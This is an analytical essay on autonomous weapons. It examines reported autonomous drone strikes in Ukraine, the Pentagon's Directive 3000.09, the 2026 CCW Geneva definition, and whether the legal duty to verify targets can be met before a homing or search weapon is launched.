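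On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that the drone was heading for the station when it crashed into a wall. Bondar called it the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone causing civilian deaths.

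Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was flying without a pilot. Similar drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas to contact an operator, and this drone's group of about six was transmitting no radio signals. An unencrypted Nvidia computer held terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of object the drone was meant to attack. The investigators believe that a person chose the petrol station and that the drone was to choose its own target there, such as a propane tank.

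All of this comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures what they were, but the published article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Several kinds of evidence still make a fairly strong case that it had no pilot. The case that it chose badly is weak, because it hit a building before reaching the station and so its ability to recognise a propane tank was never tested.

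Much of the responsibility also lies with whoever chose the station. Unlike a radar signal, which is itself evidence of military activity, a propane tank is an ordinary civilian object, so any military reason for attacking this one had to come from that person. Software that recognised propane tanks perfectly would have improved the attack's accuracy without making it any more lawful.

The precedent for this step is the missile that flies to a set point and then switches on its seeker. The precedent holds where that point contains lawful targets and little else. In June 2025 Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal kept to programmed routes and hit their designated targets automatically. It is unclear whether they recognised the aircraft or simply flew to set positions. That difference matters less on a military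 airfield, where nearly every aircraft is a lawful target, than at a petrol station in a city.

Three days before the Zaporizhzhia drone strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had already reported large numbers of such drones. Ukraine says the Russian trials there began in May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says Ukraine is running its own trials in Russian-occupied Crimea with systems that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from them.

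Some Ukrainian drones near the front may be able to do the same. In March 2026, soldiers of the Khartiia brigade described using the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). That might mean only that it can finish a dive after the link to its pilot drops.

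### Searching an area

The Russian V2U is the best candidate for a drone that searches for a target when no person has chosen one. CSIS describes a small aircraft with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, which uses its camera to look for vehicles, infrastructure and signs of human activity. Those Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, so an operator could have been involved. Those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

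In the most alarming reported incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us are said to have left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence that the group chose its own target, but drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person may have redirected the group. The lack of modems in drones from the autumn is better evidence, because nobody can redirect a drone that has no link.

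Ukraine appears to have gone this far at least once. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays the account from New Scientist and describes the test as a one-off. The manufacturer has some interest in being known as the first, and its claim is hard to reconcile with what experts were saying at the time. Bondar told Nover in a March 2025 interview for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" had not yet reached the battlefield, though a single unpublicised test could easily have escaped notice.

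None of the reasons that made the held mark defensible apply here, because no one has looked at the target or knows whether there is one. The nearest precedents are the CAPTOR mine and the Harpy, but CAPTOR had a depth limit to keep it away from ships, and the Harpy looks for a signal that few civilians produce. The Bakhmut instruction, as reported, had no meaningful target profile, so it relied entirely on the area containing only enemy fighters who could lawfully be attacked.

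### People as targets

That assumption is especially weak when the targets are people. ZIR System told CSIS that its software can identify infantry, along with civilian cars, minivans, trucks and several kinds of military equipment. The software might well find a soldier in a field, but a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight still wears the same uniform, and Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects them from attack.

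When the pilot chooses the target and the drone only keeps the lock, the pilot can look for raised hands until lock-on and will miss only a change in the last seconds. A drone that searches for its own targets has to recognise surrender by itself, and there is no sign that anyone has built one that can do so reliably. This is a practical problem in Ukraine, where troops may have nobody but a drone to surrender to. CSIS's 2025 report opens with the words of a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until the moment of surrender.

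### Dummy targets

Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as decoys. CSIS reports that good recognition software can identify decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main difficulties for both software and human operators. Both statements can be true at different times, because each side changes its decoys and developers then have to retrain their software.

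If a pilot marks a dummy, the attacker has usually just wasted a drone. Locking on from a kilometre away means the pilot loses the chance to look again at close range, when they might have noticed the mistake. The consequences can be worse if the drone selects its own target, because a dummy then affects where it attacks. An inflatable howitzer at the edge of a village may draw in a drone that would otherwise have flown past. Off the Falklands, chaff apparently diverted two Exocets onto Atlantic Conveyor in a similar way.

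### What operators and officials say

Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers mostly insist that a person still chooses the target. Zhluktenko says the operator makes the final choice, while the software recognises and follows the target and steers the drone. CSIS found in 2025 that decisions to engage remained "squarely in the human domain" and that operators could override automatic functions. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that pilots still flew drones by hand to the target area, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily.

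This describes practice, which can change quickly. As of March 2025, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon. Its forces' long-term aim was to automate everything up to the decision to engage, and the Crimean trials go beyond that. The Russian version alarms Ukrainian officers too. dev.ua quotes Colonel Serhiy Minayev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, as saying, "Machines make decisions about strikes." Evidence of how Russian forces see the matter comes largely from wreckage, Telegram posts and occasional interviews with operators.

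Jamming is no longer the only reason to delegate. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told reporters that automatic functions let one operator control more drones at once, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Ukraine's defence ministry describes technology for shooting down enemy drones that automates up to 95 per cent of the process and leaves the operator only to designate the target. This is fairly safe when the target is an uncrewed aircraft. When the targets are vehicles on a road, an operator who has to mark them for several drones in turn has less time to examine each one, and the operator's ability to examine the target carefully was the best argument for letting human judgment end at lock-on.

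## Do states treat homing weapons as a precedent for autonomous ones?

Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon in March 2025, but the United States has had an official one since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. That definition excluded most of the homing missiles and torpedoes that American forces already owned. Diplomats in Geneva wrote a similar exclusion into their own definition in 2026.

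Officials who want to exempt homing missiles from any rules on autonomous weapons have to explain how the two differ. This is a problem for the argument from precedent, because the better their explanation, the less the long acceptance of homing missiles can prove about autonomous weapons.

### What the American directive does with homing weapons

The directive binds only the Pentagon, but it is the most detailed public attempt by any government to distinguish homing weapons from autonomous ones. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it was last revised in January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), written by the leader of the group that drafted the 2012 original, calls that revision the first major update. Another update, ordered in June 2026, was due by 3 September but has apparently not appeared.

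The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the targets and the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only those targets.

How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on its class. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary procurement. An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials at each of two stages, before formal development begins and before the armed forces field it. The officials must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends and, if it cannot, will stop or ask for further instructions. They also check that its design and planned use account for risks to anything in the searched area that the operator did not mean to attack. Lawyers review the weapon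 at both stages.

Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the extra approvals, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals for an urgent military need.

The Pentagon would have had little reason to add these checks if eighty years of homing weapons had settled that a machine may choose its own target. Still, the directive bans no autonomous weapons, and its central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", leaves open when that judgment has to take place. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary, can argue without contradicting the policy that activating a search weapon is enough judgment. But the good record of homing missiles does not exempt a new search weapon from the senior review.

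The directive also does not apply to mines, so it does not classify the CAPTOR mine. A classification would be most useful there, because CAPTOR probably left a longer time between a person's decision and an attack than any other American weapon.

### One missile in two classes

Suppose a warship's crew fires an anti-ship missile at a lone frigate that a patrol aircraft has been watching in open ocean. The missile is semi-autonomous, because the crew selected the frigate and had good reason to think the seeker would find nothing else. The next day the crew fires an identical missile into a strait where enemy warships are expected, and would accept a hit on any of them. This time the crew has approved a category of target rather than selected a specific one, so the second missile looks autonomous under the directive's definitions.

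Both shots use the same hardware and software. They differ in what the crew knew and wanted, which an inspector could not learn by taking the missile apart.

One weapon can therefore be both semi-autonomous and autonomous, which is a real objection to using the class as a safeguard. The Pentagon decides whether a weapon needs senior review based on its intended use. Before development and again before fielding, officials must document that the intended use is semi-autonomous. If a squadron later starts firing the weapon into wider and busier areas, the weapon may have changed class without triggering a senior review. The directive does require a new review when an approved autonomous weapon gets substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings, and it covers modifications that turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one. But a change in tactics is not obviously a modification.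 The armed services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, but this is a weaker check than a new decision by three senior officials.

The drafters foresaw weapons with separate autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and those need the full review. This rule works for a loitering munition that can be switched between human control and full autonomy, but less well for a missile with a single mode that counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the shipping traffic.

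Still, classing weapons by hardware alone would be worse than taking tactics into account. It would put a missile fired at a lone frigate in the same class as a Harpy on patrol, although the people who launched them knew very different things about their targets. The law also judges attacks by what the attacker knew and could foresee, so a class that depends on tactics reflects legally relevant facts. But the label misleads when people treat it as a property of the weapon and cite "semi-autonomous" missiles as if every one had been fired at a selected target.

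Another weakness of the test for lock-on after launch is that it sets no minimum probability. Tactics must "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's basket, but in a crowded strait the best available tactics might still leave a one-in-three chance of finding the wrong ship. A crew that fired at those odds would meet the definition but would probably break the law of war, which the directive separately requires it to follow. The classification therefore cannot replace a legal judgment about the shot.

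Just Security's July 2026 article criticizes the routine use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, and calls for the Pentagon to tighten the definitions in the pending update. Tighter wording could settle how close together a "group" must stay, but the class would still depend on tactics unless the Pentagon gave up the idea behind it.

### How homing weapons came out of the Geneva text

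The CCW expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting what its mandate called "elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft, known as the rolling text, after each round. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of that text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The same session included a technical debate about what an autonomous weapon is.

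By December, the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This wording is a problem because it fits many existing weapons. An anti-ship missile that switches on its radar near a convoy, picks the largest echo and steers into it could be said to identify, select and engage a target. When delegations reviewed the draft again on 2–6 March 2026, some reportedly warned that the definition would cover fire-and-forget weapons and homing missiles (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

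The draft considered at the final session, which opened on 31 August, addressed this in paragraph 25(a). A system stayed within the definition if people had set only a range of potential targets or their characteristics, but fell outside it if they had determined the specific target or group of targets. The exclusion was contentious enough that in den Bosch circulated extra suggestions on paragraph 25 alone that day, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

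Much of the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's session, was over where to put the word "specific". The chair proposed "specific group of targets", but Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets". It thought the chair's version could allow a system to pick individual targets within a broader category, while its own would mean that a person had determined every target in the group. "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets", its delegate said. Panama and Colombia also wanted the word moved, as the ICRC had suggested, and New Zealand thought the move could help. South Korea agreed with the chair that moving the word would be redundant.

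The difference matters, for example, when a pilot finds ten tanks in a field and attacks them with a CBU-105, whose 40 small munitions each pick out a vehicle. The pilot has determined a specific group, but it is doubtful that the pilot has also determined ten specific targets, particularly if nobody counted the tanks or noticed an ambulance parked among them. Bangladesh's wording would arguably bring this attack inside the definition, while the chair's leaves it out.

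Ireland's delegate raised a different problem, calling the exclusion a "loophole" because it took no account of time and space. The delegate said the operator's assessment of the target "degrades" the longer a system operates and the farther it goes. Brazil had proposed an addition to deal with this. Its exact wording is not clear from the debate, but Panama described it as referring to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Germany, which wanted a broad definition, thought the proposal might address the concern that excluding "systems like fire-and-forget" would make the definition too narrow. New Zealand asked that the exclusion, if it stayed, not imply that the excluded systems were exempt from other safeguards.

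Little of this debate concerned whether homing weapons were acceptable. Delegates who disliked the exclusion worried that it might also exempt other weapons. None of those recorded that afternoon proposed restricting a missile fired at a known ship.

### The chair's reading of paragraph 25

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. Before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the understandings on which he said the group had proceeded. An automatic United Nations transcript records them.

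The words "is capable of" govern the rest of the definition in paragraph 25, so a system's main function and intended purpose are irrelevant. The group had considered proposals to use such criteria but did not adopt them. Under the exclusion, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class within which the system works out what to attack does not exclude the system from the definition.

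This is close to the Pentagon's rule that "those tanks" can be a target group but "tanks of that model" cannot. However, the directive starts from a weapon's intended use, while paragraph 25 starts from what the weapon can do. A manufacturer therefore could not take a weapon out of the Geneva definition by declaring that it was meant only for selected targets.

The weapons described so far would fall as follows.

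| Weapon and use | What people have determined | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25, on the chair's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo fired at a submarine the crew has found | One submarine | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| HARM fired at a radar that is tracking the aircraft | One radar | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| HARM sent to a place where some hostile radar may appear | A place and a kind of signal | Probably autonomous | Probably inside |
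| Harpy on patrol | An area, a time and a list of radar types | Autonomous | Inside |
| Drone that holds a target its pilot has marked | One object, seen on video | Semi-autonomous | Outside |

The Harpy is the easiest case because its list of radar types almost exactly matches the chair's description of a category within which the system chooses.

For the torpedo, the answer holds only while the weapon follows the submarine the crew found. If it loses that submarine, circles and picks up another, it is attacking a target that nobody chose. The same problem arises with the drone if its software can search again for a target it has lost.

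HARM needs two rows because its class depends on what the crew knows. The crew has determined a target if it sends the missile to a battery that appears in that morning's photographs, even if the battery's radar is silent at launch, but not if it sends the missile to a valley to attack any radar that turns on there.

The chair's statement did not settle whether the exclusion depends on what a weapon can do or on what people determined for a particular attack. If capability governs the whole sub-paragraph, every HARM with a pre-briefed mode falls inside the definition, because it can attack a radar that nobody chose. The exclusion would then cover only weapons that cannot find a target themselves, and would leave out many of the missiles it was apparently written for. If the exclusion depends on the particular attack, the same missile could fall inside the definition on one flight and outside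 it on the next, as it can under the American directive. In den Bosch asked delegations to read the sentences of the sub-paragraph "together and consistently", which fits both readings. The second seems more likely, because states with large stocks of homing missiles would hardly have agreed to the first.

Ireland's objection also remains, because the chair's statement put no limit on how long before impact people may determine the target, or how far the target may move in the meantime. A drone swarm sent after a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier would seem to qualify for the exclusion at launch, regardless of what the tanks did afterward.

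When the chair asked for comments on these understandings, only Turkey spoke, and its delegate began by saying the statement would not be about paragraph 25. An uncontested statement by a chair can help people interpret a text later, but it is weaker than the same explanation in the text itself, and a government that wanted a wider exclusion could still argue for one.

A weapon that meets the definition is also not necessarily prohibited. The draft debated in August prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires, which the ICRC (2026) linked to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Another paragraph required human judgment and control. A Harpy sent to attack missile batteries in an otherwise empty desert might satisfy both. So the Geneva text can support the view that search weapons are sometimes lawful, but it does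 not support using the torpedo or the anti-ship missile as a precedent for them, because it puts those weapons in a different category.

### The Review Conference

The expert group asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse its work and decide what should follow. According to Løvold (2026), whose *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* is highly critical of the outcome, a majority of states there backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed during the last night. Because the work proceeds by consensus, any one state can hold up a binding rule.

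Paragraph 25 is therefore still a working definition for an instrument that does not exist. For now, a government that launches a homing missile or a Harpy is bound by the same general rules as before.

### What the lack of a ban proves

Supporters of the argument from precedent often begin with the fact that no treaty forbids fire-and-forget weapons. This matters because states can generally do what international law does not prohibit, so anyone who thinks a homing torpedo is illegal has to identify the rule it breaks.

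No special treaty covers homing weapons, but the general rules still govern every attack. The dispute about autonomous weapons is mostly over what those rules require, such as how much a person must know about a target before approving an attack. The lack of a treaty on homing weapons does not settle that dispute.

Governments can also decline to prohibit a weapon without having considered how it finds its target. Unlike the Hague rule on torpedoes and the cluster munitions treaty, the San Remo Manual came out of a debate on that question, but the experts who wrote it were not acting for their governments.

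### What weapons reviews prove

National weapons reviews are more relevant, because reviewers must decide whether a particular weapon is lawful. Many of the governments that field homing weapons have presumably found them lawful. Their reviews would be valuable evidence if more of them were public, since anyone reviewing the Harpy would have to explain how an operator can approve an attack on a radar that nobody has yet found.

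A legal review covers only the weapon's expected use. If British lawyers approved the original Brimstone for use against Soviet tank columns, their approval would not automatically extend to its use on a road in Afghanistan. Favourable reviews of homing missiles would therefore show that many lawyers accepted judgment at launch in the conditions they had in mind. Anyone citing those reviews as a precedent would need to know what the conditions were.

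States also disagree about what duty they are fulfilling when they conduct legal reviews. Before the September report was adopted, Turkey said it would conduct the reviews the report mentions only in accordance with its own obligations, which do not include Additional Protocol I.

### What practice proves

The most ambitious version of the argument is that eighty years of using homing weapons have created customary law. The statute of the International Court of Justice describes customary law as "a general practice accepted as law". For a practice to qualify, governments must follow it widely and consistently, and they must do so because they believe the law requires or allows it, not just out of habit.

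Many navies and air forces have fired homing weapons in many wars with nobody steering them after launch, which easily meets the requirement of state practice. The second requirement, that states believe the practice is lawful, is harder to show. Governments rarely explain why they think a torpedo is lawful, so most of the evidence is the lack of protest.

In its 2018 conclusions on custom, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, accepted that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided that the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Other governments knew what anti-ship missiles and HARM did. The wrecked house in Sofia gave Bulgaria good reason to complain, but its complaint was about its territory. This is decent evidence that states accept human judgment ending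 at launch when a person has chosen a target.

Both conditions are doubtful for the Harpy. There are hardly any publicly known attacks with it, so other states have had little occasion to object. Their silence may reflect acceptance, or they may never have had to consider the question.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice also counts towards interpreting a treaty if it establishes that the parties agree on its meaning. Britain, France, Germany and Sweden are parties to Additional Protocol I, and their Brimstone missiles and BONUS and SMArt 155 shells suggest that they think a person can meet the Protocol's duties before a weapon picks out a vehicle in a small area or a known group. Practice with weapons that search more widely comes largely from other states. Of the five states known to have the Harpy, only China and South Korea are parties to the Protocol.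 Neither has a published record of using it, so their purchases are weak evidence of agreement among all the parties.

The Geneva report does little to fill the gap. According to the United Nations transcript, Portugal's delegate told the group during the last days of drafting, "We are not codifying or developing new international law", and France's described the text as a compilation of elements. Turkey went further on the final day, saying that its acceptance of the text should not be taken to acknowledge that the formulations reflected settled custom, and that references to control and human judgment set no new standard. Turkey was protecting itself against new duties, but a government that denies the text is evidence of custom can't easily cite the text's exclusion of homing weapons as evidence of a customary right.

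Other governments' demands for a treaty are just as hard to interpret. The 42 states asking to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons plainly don't think decades of practice have settled the matter in favour of such weapons. But by asking for a new prohibition, a state may be conceding that existing law doesn't contain one. Russia, by contrast, told a September meeting preparing the Review Conference that existing law applies in full, that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. These remarks, recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, are about the nearest thing to an official statement that the law leaves the timing of human judgment to each army. Austria insisted at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control. Positions this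 far apart make it difficult to argue that practice with search weapons is accepted as law in either direction.

Jensen's more modest claim, that states have not accepted a legal duty to keep a person involved in selecting each target, is better supported. It requires only that states have not agreed on such a duty, and their disagreement in Geneva is good evidence of that.

### The case for continuity

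The best legal arguments for continuity between homing and autonomous weapons rely more on the ordinary rules than on custom. *Out of the loop*, by Schmitt and Thurnher, argues that autonomy does not change the distinction between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a weapon. A weapon that is poor at telling civilians from soldiers may still be lawful where there are no civilians. The people who decide to send an autonomous weapon are still the ones who plan or decide upon the attack, so the legal duties still fall on them.

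Homing torpedoes fit this reasoning well, because crews made up for crude seekers with what they knew about the water in front of them. On this view, a newer search weapon changes how much depends on the person and how much on the sensor, and the law requires only that the two together be good enough for the circumstances.

The eight decades of American experience that Work describes also support treating homing weapons as a precedent. So does the argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that armies can manage the risk of misidentifying vehicles by restricting where they use a weapon.

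These arguments are persuasive about whether autonomous weapons can ever be lawful, but they help less in judging any particular weapon. Each one leaves the difficult judgment to the person launching the weapon, who must know that the area is free of civilians or of civilian vehicles that look like tanks. That knowledge is often available for a torpedo that runs for a few minutes. Work's record consists mostly of shots of this kind, so it is weak evidence about search weapons.

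### The complaint that nobody debated it

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who also compiled the catalogue of loitering munitions, draw a different lesson from this long history. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) they studied air-defence systems, which have had automatic functions for decades, and several disasters in which their crews shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue that engineers and armed forces gradually reduced the operator's part in decisions through many small choices about design, training and use. As each arrangement became normal, it lowered the standard for adequate human control, without open debate in any parliament or diplomatic conference.

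If this is right, long use is a poor reason for confidence, because an army can grow used to an arrangement without anyone deciding that it was good enough. The complaint also matters legally, since states can hardly have accepted a practice as law if nobody examined it.

The history of homing weapons partly supports Bode and Watts. Governments exempted sensor-fuzed shells from the cluster munitions ban during a debate about bomblets. In Ukraine, trackers that keep a drone on the target its pilot marked became common within about two years, mainly because of jamming.

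States and experts have openly debated human control over weapons, and they have not always lowered the standard for it. The San Remo participants argued fiercely about missiles that strike beyond the horizon, the Pentagon published its directive on autonomy in weapons, and states have debated autonomous weapons at the CCW for years. Britain gave a person control of the Brimstone missile almost until impact, although the self-guided version had done well in its trials.

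## Can the duty to verify a target be met before launch?

No special treaty or settled custom determines how early human judgment may end, so the answer must come from the ordinary rules on attacks. For fire-and-forget weapons, the most demanding of these is probably the duty to verify targets in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. Under this rule, the people planning or ordering an attack must take every feasible step to confirm that the target is a military objective, that it does not have special protection, as hospitals do, and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking it.

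A crew can verify a submarine it has found before firing a torpedo at it, but a crew launching a Harpy can't verify the target because nobody yet knows which radar the weapon will destroy. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch when the target isn't known beforehand. Sari does not think this makes search weapons unlawful, but it means part of the verification remains to be done after the last human decision.

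### What "everything feasible" demands

The governments that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s considered a stricter ICRC draft, which would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their objectives as military. Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the conference instead required them to do what is feasible. An attacker who takes every practicable step and still hits the wrong target has therefore not necessarily broken the rule. What is practicable depends partly on military considerations, such as the danger to troops who would have to gather more information and competing demands for scarce reconnaissance aircraft.

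States disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. According to Sari's survey, Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain expect reasonable certainty. Britain treats a possible civilian as a civilian only if the doubt is "substantial", and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do. People can apply such a standard, but software that attacks whenever a match is good enough needs someone to set a numerical threshold, and only Norway's standard comes close to providing one.

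### The four parts

Sari divides verification into four tasks:

1. **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. **Assessing reliability**, since a report may be out of date or the enemy may have planted it.
3. **Characterising the target in law**, which means deciding whether it meets the definition of a military objective and whether any rule protects it.
4. **Individuation**, or confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the information and the legal judgment concern.

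The Article expressly mentions only the third. The first two follow fairly easily from the word "verify", and the fourth from the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to particular things rather than a class. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not help anyone decide whether the vehicle a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

Sari supports this reading with military manuals and war crimes judgments. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, tried to defend attacks by pointing to the military character of the zones where they took place, but the appeals judges insisted on looking at who had been targeted in each incident. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. Both judgments are strong authority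 against treating a whole district as a target, but they are weaker authority on search weapons because neither court had to decide whether a commander may verify in advance that every object of a certain type in an area is lawful to attack.

The duty also continues after a target is approved, because the target's status can change. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit using it moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a place on an approved target list is not sufficient. In NATO's procedure, approval is based on a file about the target and may come days or weeks before the attack. The last step is positive identification, when the people carrying out the attack confirm that the object they have found is the approved one. Sari regards the duty as complete only after this step.

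### When a person has chosen the object

All four parts can be complete at launch if a person has already chosen the object. Suppose the crew of a patrol aircraft finds a frigate and checks the radar contact against what they can see. An officer decides it is an enemy warship, and a ship fires a missile at it while the aircraft is still watching. People have done everything Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires, and the missile only has to reach the frigate. The remaining risk is that something changes during the flight, which for a Harpoon lasts a few minutes.

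The person who fires need not have verified the target personally. Jensen recounts a scenario by the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot attacks through bad weather without seeing the target. A targeting cell that included a lawyer has reviewed the target, and the pilot relies on that review, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. This is ordinary practice, so the law does not require the person at the trigger to look at the target. But people had still verified a particular target before the pilot released the weapon.

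Lock-on after launch is a harder case because singling out the target then depends partly on the crew's prediction that the seeker will find the chosen ship and nothing else. The Harpoon that hit Jagvivek shows that this prediction can be wrong even when people have identified the target correctly. Sari holds that a missile fired at a preselected target does not select targets itself, but that one allowed to acquire any member of a class within a search area "shades into" a weapon that does.

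### When the weapon chooses within a category

Sari argues that the duty to verify a target is still unmet when a search weapon is launched. The duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will attack, and if the weapon is going to find that object for itself, no particular object has yet been singled out to verify.

This does not hold for every search. If reconnaissance has found three hostile radars in a desert valley, and the operator has good reason to think there are no others, he or she has verified whichever one a Harpy attacks. The operator has in effect chosen a specific group of targets, which the Geneva definition also treats differently from a category.

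Sari's argument does apply to the task the Harpy was designed for, attacking radars whose positions are unknown. The operator then relies on a general belief that any radar of a listed type that starts transmitting in the area will be hostile and lawful to attack. That belief may be well founded, but the dispute is over whether a well-founded belief about a category counts as verifying "the objectives to be attacked" or is only a good reason to expect that verification would succeed.

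### The Harpy configuration

Sari works through two simplified configurations, modelled on real weapons, to see who does what. The table compares them with the missile fired at the frigate.

| Part of the duty | Missile fired at a chosen frigate | Configuration modelled on the Harpy | Configuration modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People | People before launch, then the weapon's radio receiver | People before launch, then the weapon's camera |
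| Assessing reliability | People | The weapon, to a level of certainty that people set | The weapon, to a level of certainty that people set |
| Characterising in law | People | People, for a list of radar types | People, for several types of vehicle |
| Individuation | People, provided the seeker finds the chosen frigate | The weapon | The weapon, which may also rank and track several objects |

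In the Harpy configuration, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, build the library of signals and set how close a match must be. Sari thinks the part of the duty left to the weapon is modest for two reasons. The weapon recognises its target by the feature that defines the category, the hostile emission, so it needs no separate judgment about what the object is. It also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track the object over time.

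The first reason overstates what the Harpy can do. A radar's signal reveals its type but often not its owner, so people have to judge whether the radar is hostile. The Harpy therefore applies the operator's legal judgment directly only while the operator is right about whose radars are in the area, which the Harpy cannot check.

### The SPICE-250 configuration

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, which announced automatic target recognition for it in 2019. Before the strike, software learns what a type of target looks like, and the bomb compares this with its camera's view as it approaches. Sari reports Rafael as saying that, in normal use, the pilot selects the type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael left users to decide under their own rules whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another, and said automatic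 selection of a second target could be added later.

Sari's configuration assumes more than this. The weapon searches an area for two kinds of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions nobody knows at launch. It classifies what it finds, ranks the candidates, distributes its attack among them and tracks each chosen object until impact. This is a thought experiment about how such weapons could develop, not evidence that any air force uses the SPICE-250 this way.

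The weapon does more of the verification here, mainly because it relies on learned visual features in place of legal criteria. A camera cannot directly detect whether an object is a military objective. The software learns from examples what self-propelled guns tend to look like, so its matches are only as reliable as the link between that appearance and the legal category. That link can fail even when recognition is perfect, as with a retired gun displayed as a war memorial. A radar that is guiding missiles, by contrast, is at least doing something military at that moment.

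Verification also requires the weapon to keep tracking the right object between finding it and striking it. Sari's other worry is that a weapon that "learns" might alter its own target profile or threshold of certainty, and so begin to change the legal judgment its operator approved. Rafael describes learning that happens before the strike, so this concern seems to apply more to later systems than to the actual bomb.

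Article 57(3) also matters for weapons that rank targets. It requires an attacker who can choose between several objectives offering a similar military advantage to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A weapon that ranks by threat alone uses a different criterion. This could affect the Harpy, whose software reportedly ranks radars by threat but cannot detect which of two radars has houses around it. Its operator would have to make sure before launch that the Harpy's choice between radars could not increase the danger to civilians.

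### Proportionality depends on the surroundings

Verification establishes that a target is of a kind that may lawfully be attacked. Whether an attack on it would be proportionate depends heavily on its location, and a radar's signal carries no information about location.

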